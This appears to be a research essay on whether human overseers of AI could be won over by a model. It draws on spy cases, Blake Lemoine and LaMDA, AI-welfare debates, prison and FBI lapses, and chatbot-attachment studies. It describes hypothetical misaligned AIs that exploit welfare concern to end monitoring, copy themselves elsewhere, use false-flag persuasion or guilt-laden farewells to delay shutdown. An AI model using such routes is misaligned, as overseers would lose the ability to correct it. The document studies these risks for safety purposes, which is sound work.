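The experiments on AI persuasion went no further than petitions and £1 donations, so evidence about larger sacrifices has to come from spies. A spy inside an intelligence agency is a trusted insider who has promised to protect something but secretly helps the other side, much as an overseer who favoured an AI might. The spies were influenced by humans acting for foreign governments, not by AIs. But some of them neither took nor asked for money, so their help didn't depend on believing a promise of payment.

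### Ana Montes

Ana Montes, an analyst at the US military's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), spied for Cuba for 16 years. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) draws on more than 250,000 pages of documents, interviews with 78 current and former officials, and transcripts of Montes's debriefings.

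In 1984, Montes was a paralegal at the Justice Department and a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, where she criticised US support for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. That summer, a fellow student who secretly worked for Cuba asked her to meet some friends who needed news articles about Nicaragua translated into English. The person she met was a Cuban intelligence official. Over dinner in New York that December, Montes agreed without hesitation to work with the Cubans to help Nicaragua. She made a secret trip to Cuba in March 1985 and started work at the DIA in September. She denied that the Cubans had sent her there, although her lawyer said during plea negotiations that they had.

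The Cubans began with a small, almost innocent request to someone who already agreed with them. According to the Inspector General, they generally recruited through ideology instead of money. The pattern was similar, on a much smaller scale, in the petition experiments, where most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

Montes said she would have refused any payment. Censors blacked out part of the passage on money, but the investigators found no credible evidence that she received anything close to what Moscow paid two other American spies. Aldrich Ames of the CIA reportedly received up to $2.5 million, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI more than $600,000.

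The Cubans treated Montes with a good deal of respect. They let her decide what to tell them and how. When she became nervous about travelling to New York, they sent someone to meet her near Washington, and they avoided areas where she feared street crime. After she parted ways with a close friend who was also spying for Cuba, they took special care to assure her of their confidence in her. Montes insisted that she worked "with" the Cubans and never "for" them, and said they "were very good to me". She therefore had a relationship with the Cubans and a flattering role as well as her conviction, and nobody can say whether the conviction would have lasted 16 years without them.

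Montes kept spying after her original reason for it was gone. In 1990, Nicaraguans elected a new president, which ended the US policy that had outraged her. She then looked for a way to work on Cuba instead, explaining that the United States might invade it. An overseer who had broken the rules because of one argument might find another just as readily when the first stopped applying.

Montes gave this account after her arrest, when she had good reason to make herself look principled. Officials who studied the case also described her as immature and bent on retaliating against authority. But her behaviour fits her account fairly well, because she risked a long prison sentence (she got 25 years) for very little material benefit.

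Refusing to believe promises of payment would not have stopped her. Doubting Cuba's sincerity might have held her back a little, since she had to believe that her information would protect Nicaraguans. But much of her motive was anger at her own government, which didn't depend on trusting Cuba. That anger is like W in the earlier calculation, the value an overseer sees in acting against an employer regardless of what the AI really wants.

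### Why nobody caught her sooner

Montes's supervisors had to certify each year that they knew of no security problems, such as heavy drinking, money trouble, drug use or undeclared foreign contacts, and they saw none. She lived modestly, worked hard and won a national award for intelligence work. She also memorised secrets instead of carrying documents home, so the guards who searched bags had nothing to find.

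Montes didn't hide her opinions at first. When an investigator asked about her loyalty in 1986, she replied that citizens have a right to criticise their government. After that she was more careful about what she said at work. Many colleagues in other agencies still knew her views on Cuba and Nicaragua, but apparently none thought them extreme enough to worry about. An employer can't treat every employee who disagrees with it as a traitor, and a developer would have the same difficulty with an evaluator who thought well of a model.

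The DIA missed more specific warnings too. Montes gave false information on her job application. In 1991, reviewers were still concerned about her honesty but thought the deception was too old to act on. She later passed a polygraph. In April 1996, a co-worker reported her, partly because of her behaviour after Cuba shot down aircraft belonging to an exile group. An agent interviewed her seven months later, but other officials confirmed what she said and the agent couldn't substantiate the co-worker's suspicion.

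By 1998, investigators were looking for a Cuban agent somewhere in US intelligence, but at first thought the agent probably worked for the CIA. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General blames indifferent managers, rivalry between agencies and personal bitterness for the failure to share information that might have exposed Montes sooner. One counterintelligence official said they had caught her only because "we got lucky".

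A developer can record everything a model and its overseer write to each other, whereas the DIA had no transcript of the dinner in New York. But the record would help only if someone read it and could tell a dangerous change of heart from an ordinary opinion.

### What moved other American spies

Montes is one of 209 Americans in Herbig (2017), *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, which uses a database kept by PERSEREC, a US defence research centre. Herbig groups them by when they began spying and codes their motives from public sources. In the table, the first number is how many people had a motive as their only or main one, and the number in brackets is how many had it at all.

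| Motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (41) | 47 (58) | 25 (37) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (17) | 13 (18) | 24 (30) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (17) | 5 (22) | 10 (20) |
| Ingratiation | 5 (6) | 7 (12) | 7 (22) |
| Recognition or ego | 0 (2) | 1 (7) | 1 (18) |

The table omits coercion and thrill-seeking, which together were the main motive for only seven people. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States, so it includes ideology. "Ingratiation" means trying to win the favour of someone such as a lover, friend or handler.

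Money was the main motive for nearly two-thirds of those who began in the 1980s, but for only 37% of those who began later, when divided loyalties were the main motive almost as often. Ingratiation and recognition, which come closest to attachment and status, were rarely the main motive in any period, but in the newest group ingratiation played some part for a third and recognition for more than a quarter. People seldom commit a crime this serious just to please someone or to feel important, but these motives may be enough to sway someone who already has another reason.

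The growth of divided loyalties is smaller than it looks. Herbig points to easier travel and communication and to more people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs, but also to a broader definition of espionage, which now covers leaks and breaches of export law. The numbers are also small enough that new cases can change which motive is most common. An earlier study by Herbig, reported by The Washington Times in 2008, found that 17 of the 37 spies since 1990 had acted mainly from ideology or allegiance and 10 mainly for money. By 2017 the group had grown to 67, and money was ahead by one person.

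Of the 50 people in the newest group whose payment is known, 34 received nothing, but about half of all the unpaid spies in the database were caught before they could deliver. It is more useful to count the spies who acted from ideology or divided loyalties and didn't seek payment. There were 24 across all three periods, about 14% of the 172 people whose payment is known.

One of them, Ben-Ami Kadish, was an engineer at a US Army arsenal who lent classified documents to an Israeli official from 1979 to 1985. Kadish told the judge he thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States. Herbig finds this wish to help in many cases. One American shared secrets because he thought they might prevent a war between Ecuador and Peru, and John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, got carried away with being an expert source for journalists. None of them had to see themselves as traitors, and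 an overseer who gave an AI more freedom to speed up medical research could easily think of it as helping too.

Even spies who took money often had other motives as well. Ames later said the money mattered because it showed he was not a failure. Hanssen, despite his large payments, wrote to his Russian handlers in 2000 to complain of being ignored: "I hate silence." Such mixed motives are hard to classify, and Herbig acknowledges that the coding of motives is subjective and that spies tend to justify themselves after the fact.

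Some spies were also wrong about whom they were helping. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who mainly wanted money and a future job, believed his information was going to Taiwan, but the friend he gave it to was sending it to China. Intelligence services call this a false flag. A misaligned AI that claimed to share an overseer's cause would be using much the same method.

### The spies nobody counted

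The database contains only spies the authorities know about, and money may make a spy easier to catch. A sudden fortune attracts attention, and people who want to sell secrets have to find a buyer, who may be an undercover FBI agent. To use invented figures, if 100 people spied for money and 100 from conviction, and the authorities caught 60 of the first group but only 30 of the second, money would look twice as common a motive in the records even though the two were equally common. The records could instead overcount believers if believers were more likely to confess or to talk about their cause. Nobody knows how large the bias is, because researchers can't interview the spies who got away.

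The database also doesn't show how many people were approached as Montes was and refused. Millions of Americans have had access to secrets since 1947, and very few are known to have become spies. The cases therefore prove that some people will betray a serious trust for a cause without pay, but a developer can't use them to estimate how many of its 50 overseers would.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

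The closest case involving an AI is Blake Lemoine's. In autumn 2021, Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to LaMDA, Google's conversational language model, to test it for hate speech. According to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022), he grew concerned when the model began talking about its rights and personhood.

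Lemoine and a collaborator then interviewed LaMDA about itself. Lemoine's *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, which presents the interview, says that nobody could yet answer that question definitively but that it deserved to be taken seriously. He went further in public, saying he had concluded "in his capacity as a priest, not a scientist" that LaMDA was a person, according to Bloomberg's *Google Suspends Engineer Who Claimed AI Bot Had Become Sentient* (2022).

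He also acted on LaMDA's behalf. He told the public that LaMDA wanted researchers to ask for its consent before experimenting on it, as Story (2022) describes in *The Curious Case of LaMDA, the AI that Claimed to Be Sentient*. He published the interview and spoke to political representatives about what he saw as unethical conduct at Google. He put LaMDA in touch with a lawyer and said LaMDA had asked him to find one, as Lodewick (2022) reports in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*.

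Google put Lemoine on paid leave in June 2022 for breaching confidentiality. He titled a blog post "May be fired soon for doing AI ethics work", and he later lost his job. A Google spokesperson said that the company's ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found "no evidence that LaMDA was sentient (and lots of evidence against it)", according to Silicon Republic's *Google sidelines engineer who claims AI chatbot is sentient*. Kahn (2022) reports in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that AI researchers overwhelmingly agreed with Google.

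LaMDA didn't need to want any of this. Curtis and Savulescu quote Google's explanation that it "tends to follow along with prompts and leading questions". In the transcript that e-flux (2022) reprinted, for example, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. It answered "Absolutely". A system trained to continue conversations plausibly would probably have agreed whether it was sentient or not, so the answer was almost no evidence either way. It would have been more informative to also ask, in the same friendly tone, whether LaMDA wanted people to know that it wasn't sentient.

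This can create a loop in which an overseer suggests an idea, the model agrees and elaborates, and the overseer takes the elaboration as confirmation. Neither side has to be dishonest, and an overseer looking for signs of a scheme would find none.

Doubt about whether LaMDA had feelings could have stopped Lemoine. Google and most experts expressed that doubt, but he didn't accept it. Doubting LaMDA's promises would have been useless because it made none, and doubting its intentions would hardly have helped, since Lemoine wanted to protect it and didn't need it to pursue any cause in return.

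Unlike Montes, Lemoine acted openly. He told Google what he believed, as conscientious employees are supposed to do when they think their employer is doing wrong. He broke confidentiality, but he didn't copy LaMDA to an outside machine or falsify his hate-speech tests. A developer can respond to someone like that much more easily than to a tester who reached the same conclusion and quietly left the worst results out of a report. We would probably never hear of that tester, so the selection problem applies here too. Lemoine's case shows that people can break their duty out of conviction about an AI, even one far weaker than today's systems, but we can't tell from one public example how often this happens.

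### When concern for AI weakens control

Four years later, the company most open to Lemoine's question was Anthropic, itself an AI developer. It says it is highly uncertain whether its Claude models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, and it has taken some precautions in case they do. It interviews models before retiring them and has committed to keeping their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. After one retiring model asked for somewhere to publish its thoughts, the company gave it a blog. Some models can end conversations they find distressing.

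Anthropic gives its reasons in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. Anthropic writes that it cares about Claude's wellbeing and wants people to treat AI systems in a way that fits whatever their moral status turns out to be. It also apologises for any harm it may be doing, and admits that competition and limited time keep it from doing better.

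In 2026, a critic on an AI safety forum argued that concern for an AI's welfare could help a misaligned AI take over. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had asked the model about its situation and preferences, and said it had acted on some of its suggestions. The critic imagined a more capable and persuasive successor asking for a permanent memory that it mostly writes itself, then asking Anthropic to stop changing its values so much, to stop examining its internal workings, and to let it help direct the training of the next model. Each request would sound reasonable to people who care about the model's welfare, but granting it would remove a way of noticing or correcting a problem.

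The danger lies in how these concessions add up. Suppose a developer has five independent ways of detecting a particular kind of misbehaviour, and each works half the time. Together they catch about 97% of cases. Giving up one lowers this to 94%, which may seem a fair price for treating the model decently. Giving up four lowers it to 50%. (Real methods are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the pattern.)

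The critic cares about AI welfare and thinks its conflict with safety is real and unfortunate. One commenter added that models which talk to hundreds of millions of people could slowly shift public opinion towards giving AI systems rights, without arguing for it. The commenter pointed to the users whose attachment to GPT-4o had led OpenAI to bring it back. Others replied that treating models badly could also be dangerous, because a powerful AI might be less inclined to treat people well if they had shown it no consideration, though they conceded that kindness wouldn't guarantee good treatment in return. Another suggestion was to keep the monitoring in place for now and promise models that people will honour their harmless preferences once it is safe. That promise would have its own credibility problem, because the AI would have to decide whether to believe it.

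Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, objects to an earlier step in the argument, because he sees no evidence that current systems are conscious. He worries about AI that merely seems to be. In *Seemingly Conscious AI Risks* (2026), he and colleagues at Microsoft rate emotional dependence and loss of personal autonomy as the most likely harms. They consider two others much less likely but far more serious: an erosion of human political and economic dominance, and missed medical and scientific advances if concern about AI sentience led people to pause research.

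If scientists showed that a model could suffer, they would refute Suleyman's claim that people were caring about an illusion, but not the forum critic's argument, because a model that can suffer can also be misaligned.

### The concern could be right

An overseer can worry about a model's welfare without having been fooled. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin and 18 other researchers drew up a list of indicators of consciousness from leading scientific theories. They found little evidence that AI systems of the time were conscious, but also no obvious technical barrier to building ones that met the indicators. Meeting them wouldn't prove that a system was conscious, and the approach rests on the disputed assumption that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long and nine others, argues that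 companies should prepare now, and warns against both neglecting systems that matter morally and caring for systems that don't.

Long, who runs a research group that has interviewed Claude about its preferences, also thinks developers should be sceptical of what models say about themselves. He still favours asking them, because the answers may become more meaningful as models improve and because it sets a good precedent. His approach is more cautious than Lemoine's, since it treats a model's statements as weak evidence to investigate and doesn't require anyone to act on them.

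How much a measure meant to benefit a model conflicts with oversight depends largely on the measure. Storing a retired model's weights securely or giving it a blog barely limits the people who monitor models, while ending the inspection of a model's internal workings limits them a great deal. Letting a model end conversations falls in between, because it might use that ability to avoid a safety test. An overseer can believe that a model matters morally and still report on it honestly, much as an inspector who cares about animals can still report that a dog is dangerous. Overseers are at risk of breaking their duty when they start to see the monitoring itself as the harm.

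### Is a laboratory "captured"?

One commenter in the forum discussion claimed, as a personal impression, that Claude had already mostly "captured" Anthropic, whose staff supposedly saw it as their precious child. The documented acts (the interviews, the blog, the stored weights and the apology) show that Anthropic takes the question seriously and has spent some money on it, but they don't show that anyone removed a safeguard because Claude had won them over. Anthropic may also have commercial reasons for some of these acts, since customers like Claude's personality.

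The same commenter thought Anthropic was trying to build an AI so powerful that people would depend entirely on its goodwill, but offered no evidence for this. The commenter wanted a long halt to AI development, so that people would never be at the mercy of something they couldn't hold to account.

If some employees did want to give an AI that much power, that opinion about the future wouldn't break any duty or show that Claude had persuaded them. People who expect AI to become very capable and beneficial may be especially likely to join an AI company, and could have held the same view before they spoke to a model. To show that Claude had influenced them, someone would have to compare their beliefs before and after working with it, or find a decision about oversight that they justified by what it had told them.

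Such opinions could still cause a problem that doesn't arise in the spy cases. Montes had to hide her conviction because her employer would have stopped her. But if most of a developer's staff and managers came to believe that an AI should have more power, an overseer who acted on that belief wouldn't be breaking a duty to the employer. Nobody inside the company would have a reason to investigate, and only a regulator or an outside evaluator could object.

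## Does attachment change how an overseer does the job?

Blake Lemoine said openly that he wanted to protect LaMDA, but another overseer might grow fond of a model without telling anyone and start doing the job a little worse. Kelman's account of identification, in which people accept influence to keep a relationship, makes this plausible. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from people who monitored other people.

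### An FBI agent and his informant

James J. Smith was an FBI agent in Los Angeles who specialised in Chinese espionage. In 1982 he recruited an informant, Katrina Leung, who had good contacts among Chinese officials. She became a double agent, letting Chinese intelligence recruit her so that she could report back to the FBI. Smith had to judge whether her information was sound and whether she was still loyal. In August 1983, less than a year after he first interviewed her, they began an affair.

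The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the FBI's Handling and Oversight of FBI Asset Katrina Leung* (2006) draws on more than 300,000 pages of documents and over 100 interviews, including long ones with Smith. It describes several warnings that Smith should have acted on. In June 1990, the FBI received a report that Leung had told Chinese officials about a secret technical operation and parts of a classified programme. A manager at headquarters questioned Smith, accepted his answer about the programme and never asked him about the operation. Ten months later, the FBI learned that Leung was using an alias to talk to a Chinese handler and had given away details of current investigations.

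Headquarters left Smith to sort this out. When he confronted Leung, she said the Chinese had discovered her work for the FBI and forced her to cooperate. He told her to take a polygraph test and she refused. Smith reported only that the matter was resolved. He was more careful around her for three or four months, and then things went back to how they had been.

Over the following years Smith protected Katrina Leung. He kept describing her as reliable, and led his supervisors to believe she had recently taken a polygraph when her last one was in 1986. In 1992 another source reported that a woman called Katrina was a double agent for China. Headquarters didn't know the source had named Leung, and sent Smith and an analyst to question the source. Smith dismissed the source as a liar and a misogynist. In 1998 he told Leung all about an espionage investigation he was supervising. He later conceded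 that anything she had passed to China must have come from him.

Attachment was only one of Smith's motives. He said that Leung was too important to lose and that he believed he could win back her loyalty. His standing as a China expert had also risen with hers. And he admitted fearing that an inquiry into her disclosures would expose the affair, which would end the case and his career.

The basic calculation left out that last motive, because it assumed that an honest report costs the overseer nothing except the benefits of favouring the AI. Call the extra loss from reporting honestly D. An overseer who believes no promises then favours the AI if

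V + D > C.

Suppose an overseer's attachment makes leniency worth 20,000 and the breach has an expected cost of 50,000. The overseer refuses. But if an honest report would also expose a secret that the overseer would pay 40,000 to keep, leniency is worth 60,000 and the overseer gives in, even if nobody threatens them. Smith was confident that Leung would never blackmail him, since she had as much to lose as he did. An engineer who had spent months confiding in a model could face a similar problem if reporting its misbehaviour meant that colleagues would read the logs.

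It is harder to say how much of the leniency came from the affair, because people who weren't in love with Leung also failed to act on warnings. In 1991 an analyst at headquarters, who didn't know how much she had disclosed, thought the FBI was gaining far more from her than it was giving away and advised keeping her. In 1992 Smith's supervisor went to meet him at the airport on his return from Britain, saw Leung there and told nobody. When another analyst later drafted an order for a polygraph, a manager softened it to a suggestion, which Smith ignored. Some of these lapses probably happened just because Leung was useful and Smith was admired. The affair better explains what Smith alone did, such as misleading his supervisors and briefing Leung on cases.

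A second agent, William Cleveland, had an affair with Leung, on and off from the late 1980s. He said she never asked him for information and he never gave her any, and he passed a polygraph test that covered this. If he was telling the truth, intimacy with her did not by itself make an agent disloyal. But Cleveland wasn't responsible for assessing her, so he had fewer occasions to be lenient.

The courts never settled what Leung had done for China. A judge dismissed the charge of copying defence secrets because of misconduct by the prosecutors. Smith and Leung each pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI, and Leung also admitted filing a false tax return.

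### Favours at Clinton prison

In June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in New York State. Joyce Mitchell, who ran the tailor shop where they worked, had smuggled in hacksaw blades and other tools. Gene Palmer, a guard of 27 years, had carried some of the tools to Matt inside frozen hamburger meat, apparently without knowing they were there. The state's inspector general blamed chronic complacency among staff as well as Mitchell and Palmer, according to *Upstate prison escapees had plans to go to Mexico* (Virtanen, 2016).

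Mitchell and Palmer both gave statements to investigators, which CNN's *Ex-prison worker Joyce Mitchell's confession* (2015), ABC7 News and Good Morning America's *Corrections Officer Gene Palmer Gave Prison Escapees Paint and Tools* quote at length. The statements let readers compare many of the favours with what the prisoners gave or promised in return.

| Favour | What the prisoner offered |
|---|---|
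| Mitchell phones Matt's daughter | Daily conversation and respect, with no payment mentioned |
| Mitchell gets Matt boxing gloves and glasses with lights | A promised portrait of her children |
| Mitchell brings him brownies, cookies and other food | Continued attention, although the portrait had not arrived in time |
| Mitchell smuggles in blades, chisels and a punch | Attention and, at some point, talk of a life together |
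| Mitchell agrees to meet the escapees with a car, but stays away | A life together |
| Palmer supplies paint, brushes and tools | Finished paintings, and information about other prisoners |
| Palmer lets Sweat work on electrical boxes behind the cells | The same paintings and information, though he also called it "doing him a favor" |

Mitchell and Matt built a rapport before they traded anything. She said that he had treated her with respect and made her feel special, and that she called his daughter even though she knew it was wrong. The portrait was meant to be an anniversary present for her husband. The anniversary passed without it, but she kept bringing Matt food. An overseer who only wanted the payment would have had good reason to stop then, so this is fairly strong evidence that the relationship itself partly motivated her.

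After that, her motives are impossible to separate. Mitchell said that in April 2015 Matt began forcing her into sexual contact, and that she kept quiet because she was afraid for her husband, who also worked at the prison. She also said that she enjoyed the attention and "the thought of a different life". Fear, affection and a promise could each have led her to bring the tools. Her account is also open to doubt. She gave it to police who suspected her, and she denied any physical relationship with Sweat, but the inspector general concluded that she had improper sexual relationships with both men.

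Mitchell didn't do everything Matt asked. Several times she began a phone call meant to help coordinate the escape, but got scared and hung up. She took home the pills meant for drugging her husband and later flushed them away, and she never brought the getaway car. The car was the favour that depended most on a promised future, a life on the run with two murderers. She said she panicked and that she loved her husband, whom Matt planned to kill. She didn't say she had stopped believing Matt, so this is weak evidence that disbelief is enough protection. Her attachment to her husband seems to have been stronger than her attachment to Matt. By the time she backed out, the prisoners already had the tools they needed to escape.

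Palmer's dealings look more like ordinary exchange. He got the paintings, so he didn't have to trust Matt to deliver them later. He also got information about prisoners who were breaking the rules, which helped him do his job. A model could offer its evaluator something similar by being very good at finding faults in other models. Palmer denied knowing about the escape, and the district attorney didn't connect it to the pliers Palmer had lent. Palmer seems to have thought he was making life easier for a prisoner he got on with, which apparently wasn't unusual at Clinton. A man quoted in East Idaho News' *Inside Look at the Upstate NY Prison* recalled guards who hunted deer and shared the meat with prisoners they liked.

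Most of the staff who failed to stop the escape had no known attachment to Matt or Sweat. Sweat spent about 85 nights exploring and cutting beneath the prison. Guards should have made more than 400 bed checks in that time, and a single proper one would have caught him. If each check had an independent 1% chance of being done properly, the chance of missing him every time would have been about 2% (0.99⁴⁰⁰). The checks weren't independent, though. Guards routinely skipped their rounds, and according to Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape*, the prisoners chose a night when a guard who didn't check cells late was on duty. WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016) describes how officers searched Matt's cell in March 2015 and missed a hole about 18 inches wide in the back wall.

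Mitchell's attachment was visible. WAMC reports that she openly ignored supervisors while she pursued the two men. Officials were looking into her relationship with Sweat by February 2015, four months before the escape, but they did not interview the relevant witnesses. In 2017, after the prison had retrained its staff, another civilian worker at Clinton had an improper relationship with a prisoner. BTPM (2018) covered the new investigation that followed.

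We know about Smith and Mitchell because their cases went badly wrong. Nobody investigates a handler who likes an informant but still reports her lies, or a guard who shares food with a prisoner but still searches his cell properly. Some rapport is also part of both jobs, since an agent who couldn't get on with informants would learn very little from them. The two cases show what attachment can lead to, but a survey of ordinary overseers is a better guide to its usual effects.

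### Supervisors who say "we"

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, sent an anonymous questionnaire to every employee who worked on supervision at the two Dutch institutions that oversee the financial sector. The central bank monitors the financial health of banks, insurers and pension funds, and the Authority for the Financial Markets monitors how firms behave. On average, respondents had been supervisors for about six years and had previously spent 4.9 years in the financial sector.

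The survey measured how closely supervisors identified with the financial sector, which is related to attachment but not the same. Respondents rated six statements from 1 to 7. One was that criticism of the financial sector feels like a personal insult, and another was that they usually say "we" rather than "they" when they talk about the sector. Four more statements measured how strongly they identified with being a supervisor. They also rated their own job performance as they thought their boss would rate it.

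Supervisors who identified more with the financial sector rated their own performance slightly lower (a standardised coefficient of −0.18). Those who had worked in the sector for longer identified with it more (0.18). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of about −0.03 of time in the sector on self-rated performance, through identification. This effect is very small, although Veltrop and de Haan could distinguish it from zero.

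A strong professional identity seemed to cancel this effect. Among supervisors who identified weakly with their profession, the indirect effect was −0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to −0.02). Among those who identified strongly, it was −0.01 and the interval included zero, so feeling close to the banks did no measurable harm.

Kwak's explanation is that people belong to several groups at once and tend to act on whichever identity is most prominent at the time. In one experiment he cites, Asian-American women performed differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the researchers had first reminded them of their ethnicity or their gender. The examiner who told a bank executive "I'm one of you" was both a government official and a familiar face at the bank, and acted on the second identity in that conversation. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection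 Agency, which tends to attract people who already want to protect the environment. Before 2010, no American bank regulator had consumer protection as its main task, so few people joined one to defend consumers against banks.

The 2014 survey has a weakness as evidence of capture, because it measured self-rated performance instead of leniency. A supervisor who has adopted the banks' outlook may think that going easy on them is good supervision, and so give themselves a high rating. Someone who identifies with finance might also rate themselves poorly for an unrelated reason, such as missing their old job. The ratings were also rough, and correlated only weakly (0.17) with respondents' official yearly evaluations.

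In 2026 Veltrop et al. studied leniency directly, using an experiment and a survey of supervisors at two Dutch agencies. They found that identifying with the financial sector leads to more lenient supervision. Experience in the sector encouraged leniency indirectly, by strengthening that identification, and this effect was again weaker in supervisors with a strong professional identity. This is the most direct evidence that overseers' loyalties affect how they treat the people they oversee, and it comes from ordinary professionals rather than a case involving a love affair or smuggled tools.

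One of the 2014 results counts against the idea that contact slowly wins overseers round. Supervisors who had been in the job for longer identified with the sector about as strongly as newcomers did. Veltrop and de Haan therefore doubt that moving staff around would help much. The survey took place only once, though, so it can't rule out that the most sympathetic supervisors had already left for jobs in banking.

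When applying this to AI, it matters whether the overseer identifies with the industry or with the model. An evaluator who used to work for AI companies may say "we" about the industry, much as a former banker does about finance. That could make them lenient towards a developer even if they feel nothing for its model. The evidence on attachment to the model itself comes from people who use chatbots.

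### Growing attached to a chatbot

Several trials have followed people who talk to a chatbot regularly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less with other people.

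Participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse. The researchers did assign the topics, and people who discussed personal matters tended to become slightly less dependent than those who chose freely. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence. That one pattern is limited evidence, but it weakens the assumption that an overseer is safe if they only talk to the AI about work.

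In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 3,532 people. They adjusted a model's internal activity to vary its warmth, meaning how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but signs of attachment and the wish for future AI companionship grew. People also came to see these versions more as friends and less as tools. Moderate warmth produced more attachment than extreme warmth.

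If overseers react the same way, asking them whether they enjoy working with a model would be a poor test of attachment. An evaluator could honestly report being bored with it and still be reluctant to see it go. In the earlier calculation, v, the immediate benefit of being lenient, could then grow even as the pleasure fades.

Not every trial finds much of an effect. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Overall, the chatbot made no significant difference to their social health or relationships. But these outcomes concern people's lives with other humans, so they could miss attachment to the chatbot itself.

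People may also find it hard to end a conversation with a chatbot they aren't attached to. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found that around 40% of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints of something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults who had only just started using the chatbot, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Sending a few more messages is a trivial concession, but delaying the end of a conversation is the mildest form of delaying a shutdown.

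### The return of GPT-4o

Users' attachment once helped reverse the withdrawal of a model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users immediately objected. Some had practical complaints about their work, while others wrote as though they had lost a friend or partner. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

The users were customers with no duty to judge whether GPT-4o was safe. They influenced the decision by complaining in public and threatening to cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI's managers could have given in for commercial reasons, without feeling any attachment to GPT-4o themselves. The episode is therefore poor evidence that attachment corrupts overseers, but better evidence that they may have to resist public pressure. An evaluator who recommends withdrawing a popular model may now expect an outcry, and so may managers.

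The reprieve lasted about six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That could still mean hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI retired the model on 13 February despite renewed protests. Users' attachment had delayed the retirement without preventing it. The delay let some people keep a chatbot they liked for another half a year, but the same delay could give a model that was looking for a chance to copy itself elsewhere all the time it needed.

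### From feelings to lenient reports

Attachment can corrupt an overseer only if the overseer becomes attached to the model and the attachment makes them more lenient. These trials support the first step for some users. None tested the second, because they measured loneliness, dependence, wanting and time spent, and no participant had to decide whether the chatbot had done anything wrong.

The human studies support the second step, but only for feelings about people or a whole industry. For overseers of AI, we don't know how large the effect is at either step, and two modest effects can combine into a very small one, as they did in the Dutch survey.

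The first link could be weaker than the trials suggest. Overseers spend their days provoking a model to lie or misbehave, and they may watch a dozen copies do so at once. That should make it harder to see the model as a unique companion. They also know that another tester can start a new copy with no memory of them. But most participants in these trials talked to a chatbot for a few minutes a day over a few weeks, while an evaluator may work with the same model all day for months.

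Whether attachment changes how an overseer does the job may depend on the task. Smith could protect Leung for years because nobody else knew her case as well as he did, and judging her was mostly a matter of interpretation. An evaluator who reads transcripts and decides whether a model was confused or deceptive has much more room to be lenient than one who runs an automated test and records the score.

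No published study seems to measure attachment among people who evaluate AI systems, or compare it with the reports they write. Researchers could adapt the Dutch questionnaire quite easily by asking evaluators whether criticism of a particular model feels like a personal insult. The same evaluators could then grade ambiguous transcripts, some labelled with the name of the model they work with and some with another model's name. If attached evaluators were more forgiving only when they saw the familiar name, attachment would be the likely reason. The main difficulty would be finding enough people. METR's team inside Anthropic has six members, so a study would have to recruit evaluators from many organisations, and the most attached might be the least willing to take part.

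## Does flattery work on people who know its purpose?

Flattery may affect even people who see through it. Most of us think we can see through compliments from someone who wants something, and an overseer has more reason than most people to wonder why an AI is being nice. But even an evaluator who feels no attachment to a model may enjoy hearing that their questions are the sharpest it has ever received.

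### Looking up to an AI and being looked up to by it

Status can influence an overseer in two ways that are easy to confuse. The overseer may defer to the AI because it has high status, much as Kwak thinks bank regulators deferred to prestigious bankers. Or the AI may raise the overseer's own status by praising their work or treating their role as special. Either can happen without the other, since an evaluator can be in awe of a model that never compliments anyone, or think a model is rather stupid and still be pleased when it calls their work brilliant.

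Distrust should affect deference to a model and the influence of its praise differently. An overseer who doubts a model's competence has a reason to stop deferring to it, but to discount its praise, they have to doubt that the praise is sincere or suspect that the model would say the same to anyone.

### Empty praise from a computer

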